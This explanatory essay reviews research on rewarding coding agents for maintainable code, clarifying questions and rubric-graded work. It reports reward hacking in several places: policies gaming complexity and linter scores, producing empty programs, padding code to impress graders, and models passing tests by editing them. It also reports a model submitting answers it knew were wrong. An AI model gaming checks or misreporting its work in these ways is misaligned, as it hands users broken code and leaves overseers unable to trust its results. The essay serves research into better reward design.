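*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark that applies maintainers' standards to models later than those in METR's study, though it doesn't replicate that study. More than 20 open-source maintainers built its 150 tasks from their own projects and wrote the criteria for merging a solution. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as a blocker.

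The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These are weighted scores on deliberately difficult tasks, so they can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates. They are also out of date, because Cognition, the benchmark's developer, now publishes results for version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

One of the tasks shows how a maintainer can see a problem that no test would find. The agent had to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING`, for a C++ program and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the helper and wrote the other lines directly to the error output. The result on screen is correct, but if someone later changes the helper to write to a file, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file and the rest to the screen. In Parnas's terms,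 the helper was supposed to hide the decision about where warnings go, but the agent's code repeats that decision outside the helper.

Some evidence suggests that newer models write more maintainable code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and ran new experiments. Across thirteen current models, maintainability scores rose with general capability. However, those scores come from automatic measures, whose weaknesses matter much more when the measures are used as rewards.

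### Complexity scores

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function. It is usually one more than the number of decisions, such as `if` statements and loops. Programmers use it to find functions that are hard to understand and test.

Suppose a function checks whether a date is valid by making 20 decisions in order over 64 lines, such as whether the month is between 1 and 12, whether the day is at least 1, and whether the date is April 31. A person can read it from top to bottom. A policy rewarded for low complexity could split it into ten functions with two decisions each. Every function except the last would end by calling the next and passing on the year, month and day.

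| Measure | One function | Ten functions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Highest complexity of any function | 21 | 3 |
| Average complexity per function | 21 | 3 |
| Sum of all complexities | 21 | 30 |
| Lines of code | 64 | 90 |
| Structural erosion | 100% | 0% |
| Functions to open when tracing a date | 1 | Up to 10 |

The second-to-last measure, structural erosion, comes from Orlanski and colleagues. It is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. The original function has a complexity of 21, so all of its mass, 21 × 8 = 168, counts as eroded. Each of the new functions has a mass of 3 × 3 = 9, which doesn't count because its complexity is only 3.

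The program has the same logic as before, but someone who wants to know why it rejects 29 February 1900 may have to follow the date through ten functions. Moving just the leap-year rule into its own function would improve the program, because other parts could then use it. That would only lower the highest complexity from 21 to 19, if the tool counts `and` and `or` as decisions, so the worse design would earn the higher reward.

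The sum in the fourth row increases, but a policy could lower it by putting everything back into one function. A single number can't measure whether the boundaries between functions are in useful places.

Research on whether these scores predict anything is also discouraging. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human- and AI-written functions, in which complexity measures added little information beyond length. A related score, cognitive complexity, gives extra weight to nested decisions. In an analysis of about 24,000 ratings, it correlated with how long people took to understand code, but results were mixed on whether they understood it correctly. The Maintainability Index combines length, complexity and the number of operators and operands. It should predict how well code copes with change, but in one experiment Kadam describes, some systems that scored well on it lost correctness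 when the requirements changed.

### Linter warnings, small changes and familiar style

A linter's warnings, such as those for unused variables or missing documentation, take little compute to produce and are often right. Ouyang and colleagues tested the score from the linter Pylint as their static-checking reward, calculating it only for code that parsed. But a nearly empty program produces no warnings, and a programmer can turn off many warnings with a comment.

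Kadam had models repeatedly revise their code to remove an analyser's warnings. He compared this with having each model write several programs and using a scoring rule to choose the best, with the same number of calls to the model. Repeated revision did better only on the analyser's own count of issues. A separate model that judged the code rated the revised programs lower for every model tested. The experiment involved no training, but reinforcement learning would optimise the same measure for much longer.

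Training could also reward small changes. Reviewers dislike patches that touch unrelated files, and FrontierCode checks which files a solution changes and how many lines it adds. Its limits are specific to each task, because a maintainer knows roughly how large a good solution is. A general reward for small changes would discourage restructuring. For example, if a new feature needs a leap-year rule that is already inside a long function, copying the rule changes one line, while moving it into a shared function changes several.

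Repeating that choice leads to functions like the `main` function that Orlanski and colleagues found in a program by Claude Opus 4.7. It grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds of new requirements. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the repeated logic into a helper.

Resemblance to the project's existing style is the last of the measures that are easy to compute. Automatic formatters can check spacing and naming, and other tools can compare a change with the rest of the code. This addresses a real complaint, since METR's maintainers rejected patches for ignoring project standards. But both ways of printing a long warning in the `LOG_WARNING` example could follow the project's formatting rules, so checking those rules might not distinguish between them. Rewarding resemblance also preserves bad habits, since a thirteenth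 copy of the leap-year rule would match the style of the booking system that already has twelve.

### Training with program analysis

In the clearest reinforcement learning experiment on these measures, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combined tests with an automatic search for defects. The reward for a program that runs is:

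r = α · q + (1 − α) · f

Here q is 1 if the analysis finds no defects and 0 otherwise, f is the share of tests the program passes, and α sets the balance between them. A program that doesn't run gets a reward of −1. For maintainability, the analysis used MyPy, a Python type checker, to find missing type annotations and mismatched types.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with each part of the reward alone and with both together. The table shows the results on 519 programming problems for the largest and smallest models.

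| Reward | 7 billion parameters: passes tests | No defects found | Both | 0.5 billion parameters: passes tests | No defects found | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% | 19.7% | 21.8% | 5.0% |
| Tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% | 25.1% | 17.3% | 7.5% |
| Analysis only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% | 4.4% | 99.8% | 4.4% |
| Tests and analysis | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% | 30.6% | 95.6% | 29.1% |

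When trained on the analysis reward alone, the small model wrote code that had almost no detectable defects but almost never worked. In early experiments on another dataset, models trained this way produced empty programs or just comments. The combined reward avoided this, and with it the larger model passed as many tests as it did when trained on tests alone.

Training only on tests can also make an unmeasured quality much worse. On a set of database tasks, 88.2% of the programs the 7-billion-parameter model originally wrote were safe from SQL injection, a common attack. After training on tests alone, its pass rate rose from 64.7% to 87.1%, but only 5.9% of its programs were safe. With the combined reward, 85.9% of its programs were correct and 100% were safe, according to the same analysis that had provided the reward.

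These results show that models can learn rules that a tool can check. They show little about architecture, because the reference solutions for the 519 problems and the training set averaged 152 tokens, and programs that short don't need much architecture. Yao and colleagues also used the same kind of analysis for training and for the final scores, and they didn't ask anyone to modify the programs afterwards.

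The combined formula can also score a function that fails every test above one that passes most of them. With α at 0.5, a perfectly annotated function that fails every test earns 0.5, while one that lacks an annotation and passes 80% of the tests earns 0.4. Masud and colleagues recommend adding rewards for secondary qualities only after the tests pass, and describe a method, Posterior-GRPO, that does this for the quality of a model's reasoning.

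That rule stops neat but broken programs from outscoring working ones, but GRPO can still let a minor measure strongly affect training. Suppose all eight programs in a group pass, and the trainer adds a bonus of 0.01 for low complexity, which four of them earn. The mean reward is 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the division by the standard deviation, they would be +0.005 and −0.005. GRPO would also assign +1 and −1 if the four programs without the bonus had failed every test. As a model gets better at passing tests, every program will pass in more of its groups, and the complexity score will determine more of what it learns.

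### Making agents extend their own code

A more faithful way to measure maintainability is to request the later changes. *SWE-CI* (2026) defines maintainability as whether code still works correctly through future modifications. SlopCodeBench also lets the agent choose the original design.

The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only what a user or another program can observe, and the agent cannot see the tests. To pass, the code must meet the new requirements and all the earlier ones that still apply.

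None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 14.8% of checkpoints. Structural erosion increased during 77% of the attempts, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, increased during 75.5%. On average, 68% of the complexity in the agents' programs was in highly complex functions, compared with 34% in 473 human-run projects. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents were building small programs from scratch and their prompt asked only for a working solution.

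A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid reduced GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints it passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. If erosion were a main cause of later failures, such a large reduction should have raised the pass rate. Either the prompt did some other harm, or the erosion score doesn't measure what makes code hard to extend.

SlopCodeBench also can't show how much an agent's earlier code contributed to a later failure, since the later requirements may be harder. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, separated these causes. They took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects and ran each later task twice with the same agent and hidden tests, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The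 table shows how often five coding systems, each with two models, completed the later task with all earlier tests passing.

| State of the agent's earlier code | Later tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Agents did much worse overall with their own code than with human code, but the whole disadvantage came from cases where their code already failed earlier tests. When it passed them, the agents did about equally well with either. Pan and colleagues then removed tasks that the earlier changes had already completed, along with a few they couldn't check, and the agents did 2.7 points better with their own code (interval −0.5 to +6.1).

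This is good evidence against the idea that code from agents is always harder to build on, but weaker evidence about architecture. Half of the projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, the typical human change was 17 lines long, and each sequence had only three steps. The agents also worked within designs that people had chosen, whereas in SlopCodeBench they chose the designs themselves. Finally, agents did the later work, and they may cope well with code that people find confusing.

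Pan and colleagues also looked for properties of a change that could predict failure on the next task. They found no clear association with the change's length, its complexity or its distance from the files that developers had edited, but there were only 36 failures, so they could have missed a moderate effect. A change was more likely to help if it had already touched functions that the next task needed, but nobody can calculate that without knowing the next task.

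### A late and noisy reward

Using later changes as a reward creates a credit-assignment problem, because it's hard to tell which earlier choice deserves the credit or blame. If the code-search tool fails when the agent adds Rust at the fifth checkpoint, the cause could be the original design, a careless edit at the third checkpoint or a bug in the new code. A single score at the end either raises the probability of every token from all five checkpoints or lowers it for all of them.

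The trainer could continue each first version many times and average the results, but this gets expensive. Suppose a good design raises the chance of success at the fifth checkpoint from 40% to 50%. With m continuations of each design, the standard error of the difference is about 0.7 / √m, so m must be about 200 for the 10-point difference to be twice its standard error. Continuing two designs 200 times each through the four remaining checkpoints would take 1,600 agent runs. At GPT-5.5's average of $1.51 per checkpoint in SlopCodeBench, comparing two designs for one program would cost about $2,400. Training could spread the comparison over many programs, with fewer continuations of each, but the signal would still be weak compared with an immediate test result.

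Pan and colleagues' paired runs suggest a way to remove some of the noise. The trainer could reward a change by how much better the next task goes when it starts from the agent's code instead of the developers'. This subtracts the difficulty of the next task, just as an ordinary baseline subtracts the difficulty of a prompt.

In their results, the agent's code already failed earlier tests in about two-thirds of the cases, and those cases produced the whole loss. A reward for later success would therefore mostly teach agents to get the earlier tasks right and keep that code working. The trainer can reward that immediately, and with far less computation, by running the tests.

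In real projects the delay can be much longer. Kadam cites a study of GitHub projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor. Development sped up a lot but only temporarily, while the increases in code complexity and analyser warnings lasted. A reward based on the first few weeks would have favoured whatever caused both the speedup and the lasting problems.

### Whether richer environments can grade design

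Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, agree that maintainability and technical debt (the future cost of shortcuts in code) are much harder to grade than test results, but they see the problem mainly as a shortage of good training environments. Many environments at the time lacked ordinary parts of a programmer's job, such as internet access or several colleagues. They expect larger and more varied environments to produce general engineering skill, much as larger collections of text produced general language skill. Their company, Mechanize, was founded to provide such environments, so it would profit if they are right.

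Timbs takes the opposite view in *Why Software Is Not an Easily Verifiable Domain*. Compilers, tests and proofs can check a program against a requirement, but someone has to decide which requirements matter. Timbs accepts that penalizing complexity helps, but argues that it only moves more of the specification into the reward. For example, a programmer might fix a bug by adding a special case for user number 543. The fix can pass every check that a proper repair would pass, but it makes the program slightly harder to explain. On this view, good design depends on understanding the problem, and the code records only part of that understanding.

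The disagreement depends largely on whether simulated changes can stand in for real ones. AlphaZero gives Mechanize's position some support, because it learned to judge chess positions from the results of games alone. A policy could similarly learn to value designs that tend to survive later requests. However, the rules of chess never change, and AlphaZero could generate realistic continuations by playing itself. Requests for new software come from customers, competitors and lawmakers. Someone building an environment has to guess what they will ask for, and the policy will learn to prepare for those guesses. If most of the training tasks end by adding support for three more programming languages, the policy may build an interface for new languages into programs that will only need one.

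Timbs is right that this would still be a proxy, but an imperfect proxy can still improve a model, as test suites have shown. Results from recent models are mixed. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7, and we can't tell from these figures how much the training rewards contributed. A better test would be to reward one copy of a model for immediate test results and another for results after later changes, then have programmers extend the code without knowing which copy wrote it.

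## Rewarding questions about unclear requirements

Designing a program always involves some guessing about future requests, but when the current request is unclear, a programmer can usually ask. Suppose a company wants its leap-year function to handle historical dates but doesn't say which calendar to use. The year 1500 was a leap year in the Julian calendar, which Europe used at the time, but it isn't one if the Gregorian rule applies to all years, as it does in Python's date library.

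In an ordinary repository task, the policy has the issue, the code and a command line, but nobody to ask about unclear requirements. Asking a question uses up one of a limited number of turns. If the policy stops to wait for an answer, the hidden tests run on unfinished code and fail.

### Ask or guess

Suppose there is a 70% chance the company wants the Gregorian rule for all dates and a 30% chance it wants the Julian rule for old dates. The policy can implement either rule correctly. A correct program receives a reward of 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.1.

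| Choice | Expected reward if someone answers | Expected reward if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the likelier reading | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ask, then write the program | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

The 0.6 is a maximum because it assumes that the policy disregards the reply and guesses. More generally, if p is the probability of the likelier reading, q the chance of a useful answer and c the penalty for asking, then asking is better when q(1 − p) > c. In this example, asking is better if the user gives a useful answer more than a third of the time. With the same penalty, a policy that is 95% sure of the likelier reading should never ask.

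If hidden tests supply the reward, GRPO would teach the policy to guess what an unclear requirement means instead of asking. Suppose a task doesn't say which leap-year rule to use, and its tests expect the Gregorian one. In a group of eight rollouts, five guess that rule and pass, one guesses the Julian rule and fails, and two stop to ask and also fail. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.77 and each failing one gets −1.29, so training discourages asking as strongly as guessing wrong. Rollouts that ask would also fail on another project whose tests expect the Julian rule. Over many tasks, the policy learns which reading usually passes. This knowledge of programming conventions is useful, but it doesn't help a user who wants the less common reading.

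Filtering out unclear tasks before training, as the Qwen team did in *The Verification Horizon*, also removes the tasks on which a model could learn when to ask for clarification.

### How often models ask

In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), first released as *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues measured this habit. They had GPT-4o shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It could see the full issue, and if the issue didn't contain the answer to a question, it replied that it didn't have the information.

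The models almost never asked questions when the prompt didn't mention asking. The researchers then gave each model a mixture of full and shortened issues and told it that it could ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask on 44% of the shortened issues and asked unnecessarily on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, these figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With the strongest prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every issue, whether or not anything was missing.

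In a separate test where the models had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama. So the better models could use the answers, but they often failed to detect that they needed them. The shortened issues should have been easy to identify as vague, since real vague issues tend to contain more technical detail.

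*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) later deleted parts of task descriptions and ran agents on the altered tasks to check whether the missing details mattered. Of the 100 altered SWE-Bench Pro tasks it kept, agents always failed on 31, had mixed results on 34 and reliably worked out the missing details on 35. The table shows how many of the 100 each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

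| Model | Attempts in which it asked | Solved without a user | Solved with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 69% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

GPT-5.2 gained the most, but it must have asked some unnecessary questions, because it asked in 81% of attempts and only 65% of the tasks required an answer.

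Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made guessing almost useless. Human annotators put three to five gaps into each of 300 tasks, half of them from SWE-Bench Pro and half involving database queries. A gap could be a missing value, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. The annotators rejected any gap that an agent could fill with a common default, and most gaps became apparent only once the agent had started work. These are the results on the software tasks, again counting success in any of three attempts:

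| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The newer GPT-5.5 asked about 55% of the gaps and solved 32% of the tasks. Success rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because a single missed gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 55% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 9% of the time. These results also show how agents cope when guessing can't work. That situation is probably less common in everyday programming, because many real requests have sensible defaults.

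Claude Opus 4.6 didn't always ask a question when it noticed a problem. On the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues classed 20 of its failures as pursuing the wrong goal or making up information. In eight of them, the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway, although it could have asked for help.

### Paying for each question

The simplest remedy, a bonus for each question, also rewards unnecessary questions. A policy that earns 0.1 per question can collect it by asking which calendar to use, what to name the function and whether the user likes comments, even if the user has already specified all three.

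Trinh and colleagues therefore measure questions with an F1 score, which combines the share of gaps found with the share of questions that were relevant. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. For training, they replaced this score with a reward that gives feedback on every question:

- +0.3 for a question about one of the gaps
- −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated question
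- at the end, the share of gaps found

This reward penalizes unnecessary questions less than the F1 score does. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds another gap adds 0.3 + 0.25, and a miss subtracts 0.1. A further question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap, so the policy still gains reward when it asks five irrelevant questions for each useful one. Every training task also contains gaps, so the policy never trains on a task where it should ask nothing.

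The reward doesn't include test results, but when the researchers trained Qwen3 32B on 120 tasks of one type, it asked better questions and solved more of the held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned more than a list of things to ask about databases. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 30 held-out tasks of each type.

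### Rewarding only the final program

Another option is to add a simulated user and keep the ordinary reward for passing the tests. This avoids rewarding needless questions, but it may also fail to reward good ones. If the policy asks which calendar to use, gets the right answer and then makes an unrelated mistake in the code, the tests fail and training discourages the question too. A rollout that guesses the calendar correctly and passes the tests gets the full reward without asking.

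In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to assign credit to each turn separately. Their benchmark, ColBench, includes tasks in which an agent has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a vague description. The agent can exchange up to ten rounds of messages with a simulated user, who sees the reference code and explains it without writing any code. To succeed, the agent's function must pass all ten hidden tests.

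The training has two stages:

1. A second model, the critic, learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task, one of which scored higher. It sees the reference code and learns to rate each turn so that the turns of the better conversation get a higher total.
2. At each turn, the policy writes 16 possible replies. The critic ranks them, and the policy learns to prefer replies from the top half to replies from the bottom half.

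If the reference code treats old dates differently, a critic that can see the code may rate a question about calendars as useful before the agent has written the function. The critic is used only during training, so the finished agent doesn't need the reference code. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B succeeded.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Writing the function without a conversation | 6.9% |
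| Conversation, no training | 22.4% |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2% |
| Preferring whole conversations that scored higher | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL, if the critic can't see the reference code | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |

The trained model matched the much larger GPT-4o. Most of SWEET-RL's advantage depended on showing the critic the reference code. But Zhou and colleagues scored only the finished functions, so part of the gain may have come from better code instead of better questions.

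*CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how a conversation might continue after a reply and rewards the reply for its estimated contribution to the whole conversation. Across three tasks, including document writing, performance rose by an average of 18.5% over the baselines. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time they spent fell by 10.4%. Applying this method to repository tasks would take a lot of compute, because each simulated continuation could require a full attempt at the task.

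### Scoring the question itself

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, avoided running the coding agent during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, only to write questions, which a simulated user answers before a separate agent starts work. A grading model scores each set of questions in four stages. A set that fails one stage gets nothing from the later ones, and each stage blocks a different way of earning an easy reward:

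- **Non-redundancy:** the issue must not already contain the answer. Otherwise the policy could ask for an exit code that the issue gives.
- **Diversity:** the questions must differ from each other and from those for other issues. Otherwise the policy could ask everyone for their software version.
- **Answerability:** the full issue must contain the answer. Otherwise the policy could ask about internal details that a user can't see.
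- **Relevance:** questions about types of information that helped agents most in an earlier experiment score higher.

The researchers tested the questions on 250 shortened issues, with the same coding agent each time.

| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
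| CLARITI without the relevance reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Full issue, no questions needed | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its clearer advantage was asking about 40% fewer questions. The reward for answerability mattered most. Without it, the agent did hardly better than with no questions.

For every issue, the relevance score gives a question about an error message a weight of 0.34 and one about expected behaviour a weight of 0.105. In the leap-year example, the question about calendars concerns expected behaviour, and asking for an error message would be useless because there is no error. The weights help on average but can favour the wrong question for a particular task.

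CLARITI also asks everything before the work starts, when some gaps aren't visible yet. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), earlier training methods teach a model to ask when its confidence falls below a threshold, and assume that the answer is equally useful at any point. But an answer about calendars is less useful after the agent has built half the booking system on the other rule.

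### Charging for the user's effort

The 0.1 cost in the opening calculation stands for the user's time, which varies with the question. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, added this cost to the reward for completing the task. Their simulated user sorts questions by the effort they require:

- A question that the user can answer from the original, detailed request is low-effort. If all the questions in a rollout are like this, it earns a bonus of 0.05.
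- A question that the user considers but can't answer costs 0.1.
- A question that would send the user to read documentation or code costs 0.5.

Another reward is for meeting the user's preferences, such as being asked all the questions at the start. The total reward can't exceed 1, so good questions can't raise the reward for a perfect solution, but bad questions still lower it.

The main training task was to find which functions in a project needed to change. This table shows the results for a 36-billion-parameter model given vague requests. A session counts as low-effort if every question was low-effort, but not if the model gave a wrong answer without asking anything.

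| Reward | F1 for finding the functions | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| Task, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The model trained only on the task found the right functions as well as the others did. The effort reward reduced the burden on users but didn't improve accuracy. A version trained without that reward asked a growing number of questions that users couldn't answer or had to research. With the full reward, the model asked about every vague request but still seldom asked about precise ones.

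On 100 full repository tasks with vague requests, the trained model's success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With the original, precise requests, it fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%.

A fixed penalty for asking questions can't suit every user. Pu and colleagues described different users to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of tool-use tasks. Over 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the user was described as sitting in on the session, waiting to help, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. Access to the user improved its progress score by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Models can therefore ask fewer questions when told that the user is busy, but for training, someone still has to decide how many points of progress justify an interruption.

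### When the user is a person

Simulated users have information that real users don't. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user could tell the agent which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5% of the issues for which it obtained this information and 37.9% of the others. The two groups of issues may have differed in difficulty, but a policy trained with such a user could learn to ask for file locations, which someone reporting a bug often doesn't know. ColBench's simulated user sees the reference code, so a policy could ask what the function should return in every case and get a description of most of the solution. Trinh and colleagues limit such leaks by revealing one prepared answer at a time, and only in response to a specific question.

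Simulated users also answer the tenth question as readily as the first. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may be more cooperative than real ones.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters in general chat. They trained copies of a small assistant that differed only in the simulated user, then had 283 people compare them. Training with an ordinary model playing the user raised the assistant's reward, but people preferred the result to the untrained assistant only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. Training with a model that had learned from real people's messages to chatbots produced an assistant that won 58.1% of comparisons. On a separate benchmark, the choice of simulated user made no significant difference for coding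 questions. Those were chat questions, which usually have a correct answer, so the result is little evidence about how an agent would handle a vague request.

The most direct evidence for coding agents comes from Sun and colleagues, who recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with three agents on 100 repository tasks. Participants gave the trained model an average rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the same model before training and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it resolved barely more of the problems, 71% against 70% before training. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants considered the number about right in 79%. It asked more high-effort questions than the other agents, although training had penalised such questions, and some participants complained that it asked too many questions or generic ones.

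The participants could see the full problem description and the reference fix, an advantage they shared with simulated users. Real customers often have no complete specification to consult. Erdil and colleagues list following such customers' open-ended instructions among the skills that are hard to grade automatically, and the Qwen team points out that people often can't state everything they want until an example exposes an omission. The company, for example, may never have considered the Julian calendar. Asking it whether 29 February 1500 should be a valid date might get a better answer than asking for its calendar policy, but a simulated user with a complete specification can answer both equally well.

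### Mistaken requirements

A request can also be clear but wrong. If the company says that every fourth year is a leap year, a good programmer would point out, before writing any code, that 1900 wasn't one. The closest test of this is in HiL-Bench, where contradictions make up 31% of the gaps in the software tasks. But a model can find a contradiction by comparing the two conflicting statements, while noticing a single mistaken statement requires facts from outside the request.

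The rewards in HiL-Bench, *SWEET-RL*, *Asking What Matters* and Sun and colleagues' system all treat the simulated user's information as correct. If that information contains a mistake, the user will confirm it, and under HiL-Bench's reward a model that objects would lose 0.1 for asking an irrelevant question. Training a model to object would require tasks with known mistakes, a simulated user who can change their mind, and tasks in which an odd requirement is deliberate. For example, a company may have to match an old spreadsheet program that treats 1900 as a leap year. The model should then accept that explanation and write the function as requested.

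## Grading by models and by users

Tests can't show whether a leap-year rule is in a sensible place or whether a web page looks right. A trainer can have a language model read and score the work, or base the reward on users' reactions. Both methods can reward qualities that tests miss, but they can also reward work that only looks good.

### From a rubric to a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a grading model scores an attempt. Training with one usually takes four steps:

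1. A person or a model writes the criteria, for one task or for all tasks, and gives each a weight.
2. The trainer collects evidence for the grader, such as the request, the code, screenshots or a record of the commands that the policy ran.
3. The grading model scores each criterion.
4. A formula combines the scores into one reward, which GRPO then uses like a test result.

The simplest formula is a weighted sum, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) explains. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also allow criteria that describe faults. They add the weights of the desirable criteria that are met and the weights of the faults that are absent, then divide by the total weight.

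The booking system needs the leap-year rule in twelve places. One attempt puts the rule in a shared function but calls it from only eleven of those places, and the other copies the rule into all twelve.

| Criterion | Weight | Shared function, one call missing | Rule copied twelve times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single function contains the rule | 5 | Yes | No |
| All twelve places call that function | 3 | No | No |
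| The change edits unrelated files (a fault) | 2 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.2 |

This reward is higher for the attempt that calls the shared function, even if both attempts pass the tests. People can also read and change the criteria, which is much harder with the learned reward models of RLHF. But the reward works only if the grader notices the missing call and someone has thought of the right criteria.

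### Three requirements

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team judges rewards for coding agents by three requirements. A reward should be scalable, meaning it takes little enough compute to run on every attempt in training. It should be faithful, meaning it reflects what the user wants. And it should be robust, meaning it stays accurate on unusual attempts and while a policy is optimising against it.

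The team argues that most grading methods achieve only two of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Tests are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what people want. Grading models are scalable and faithful, but a policy can learn to exploit them. Expert review is faithful and robust but too slow and expensive for training.

These labels are rough, because models have passed tests by editing them and even maintainers' verdicts are noisy. The three requirements are still useful for comparing the rewards the team tried where tests were missing or too narrow.

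### Grading web pages

A web page can run without errors and still have overlapping text or a button that does nothing. The Qwen team first built a grader that uses the page's source code and screenshots to score each checklist item from 0 to 10. Across 671 tasks, the checklists averaged 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concerned function, 19.0% content and 13.3% visual quality. The rest covered layout, ease of use and technical points.

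The team had the grader score pages made by eight models and compared the results with human judgements. The rank correlations imply that it put 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did, depending on which model did the grading. But on 15,698 individual comparisons, it agreed with people only 34 to 41% of the time. Guessing would agree 50% of the time if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably account for some of the disagreement.

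Individual comparisons matter more for training. Errors on single pages partly cancel out in an average over 671 tasks, but GRPO compares only a few attempts at the same task. The grading model that ranked the eight models better was worse at individual comparisons, so ranking models well doesn't guarantee that a grading model will give good rewards.

Code and screenshots also leave out what happens when someone uses the page. If a booking form should reject 29 February 1900, a grader can find a function called `validateDate` in the code without discovering that the submit button never calls it. The team therefore built an interactive grader that works in three stages:

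1. A planning model reads the rubric and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A browser carries out the actions and records what happens.
3. A grading model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the rubric.

The planner writes all its actions at once because deciding after each one would cost more and let early mistakes affect later steps. It may miss a problem that appears only after the page responds unexpectedly.

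The Qwen team then used three graders as rewards in reinforcement learning. With the two that didn't operate the page, the policy wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised its score. With the interactive grader, the code's length stayed stable and test scores were higher. A likely reason is that extra code looks like extra features to a grader that can't try them. The interactive grader also reads the code, so extra code could still mislead it, but it has evidence of whether the features work.

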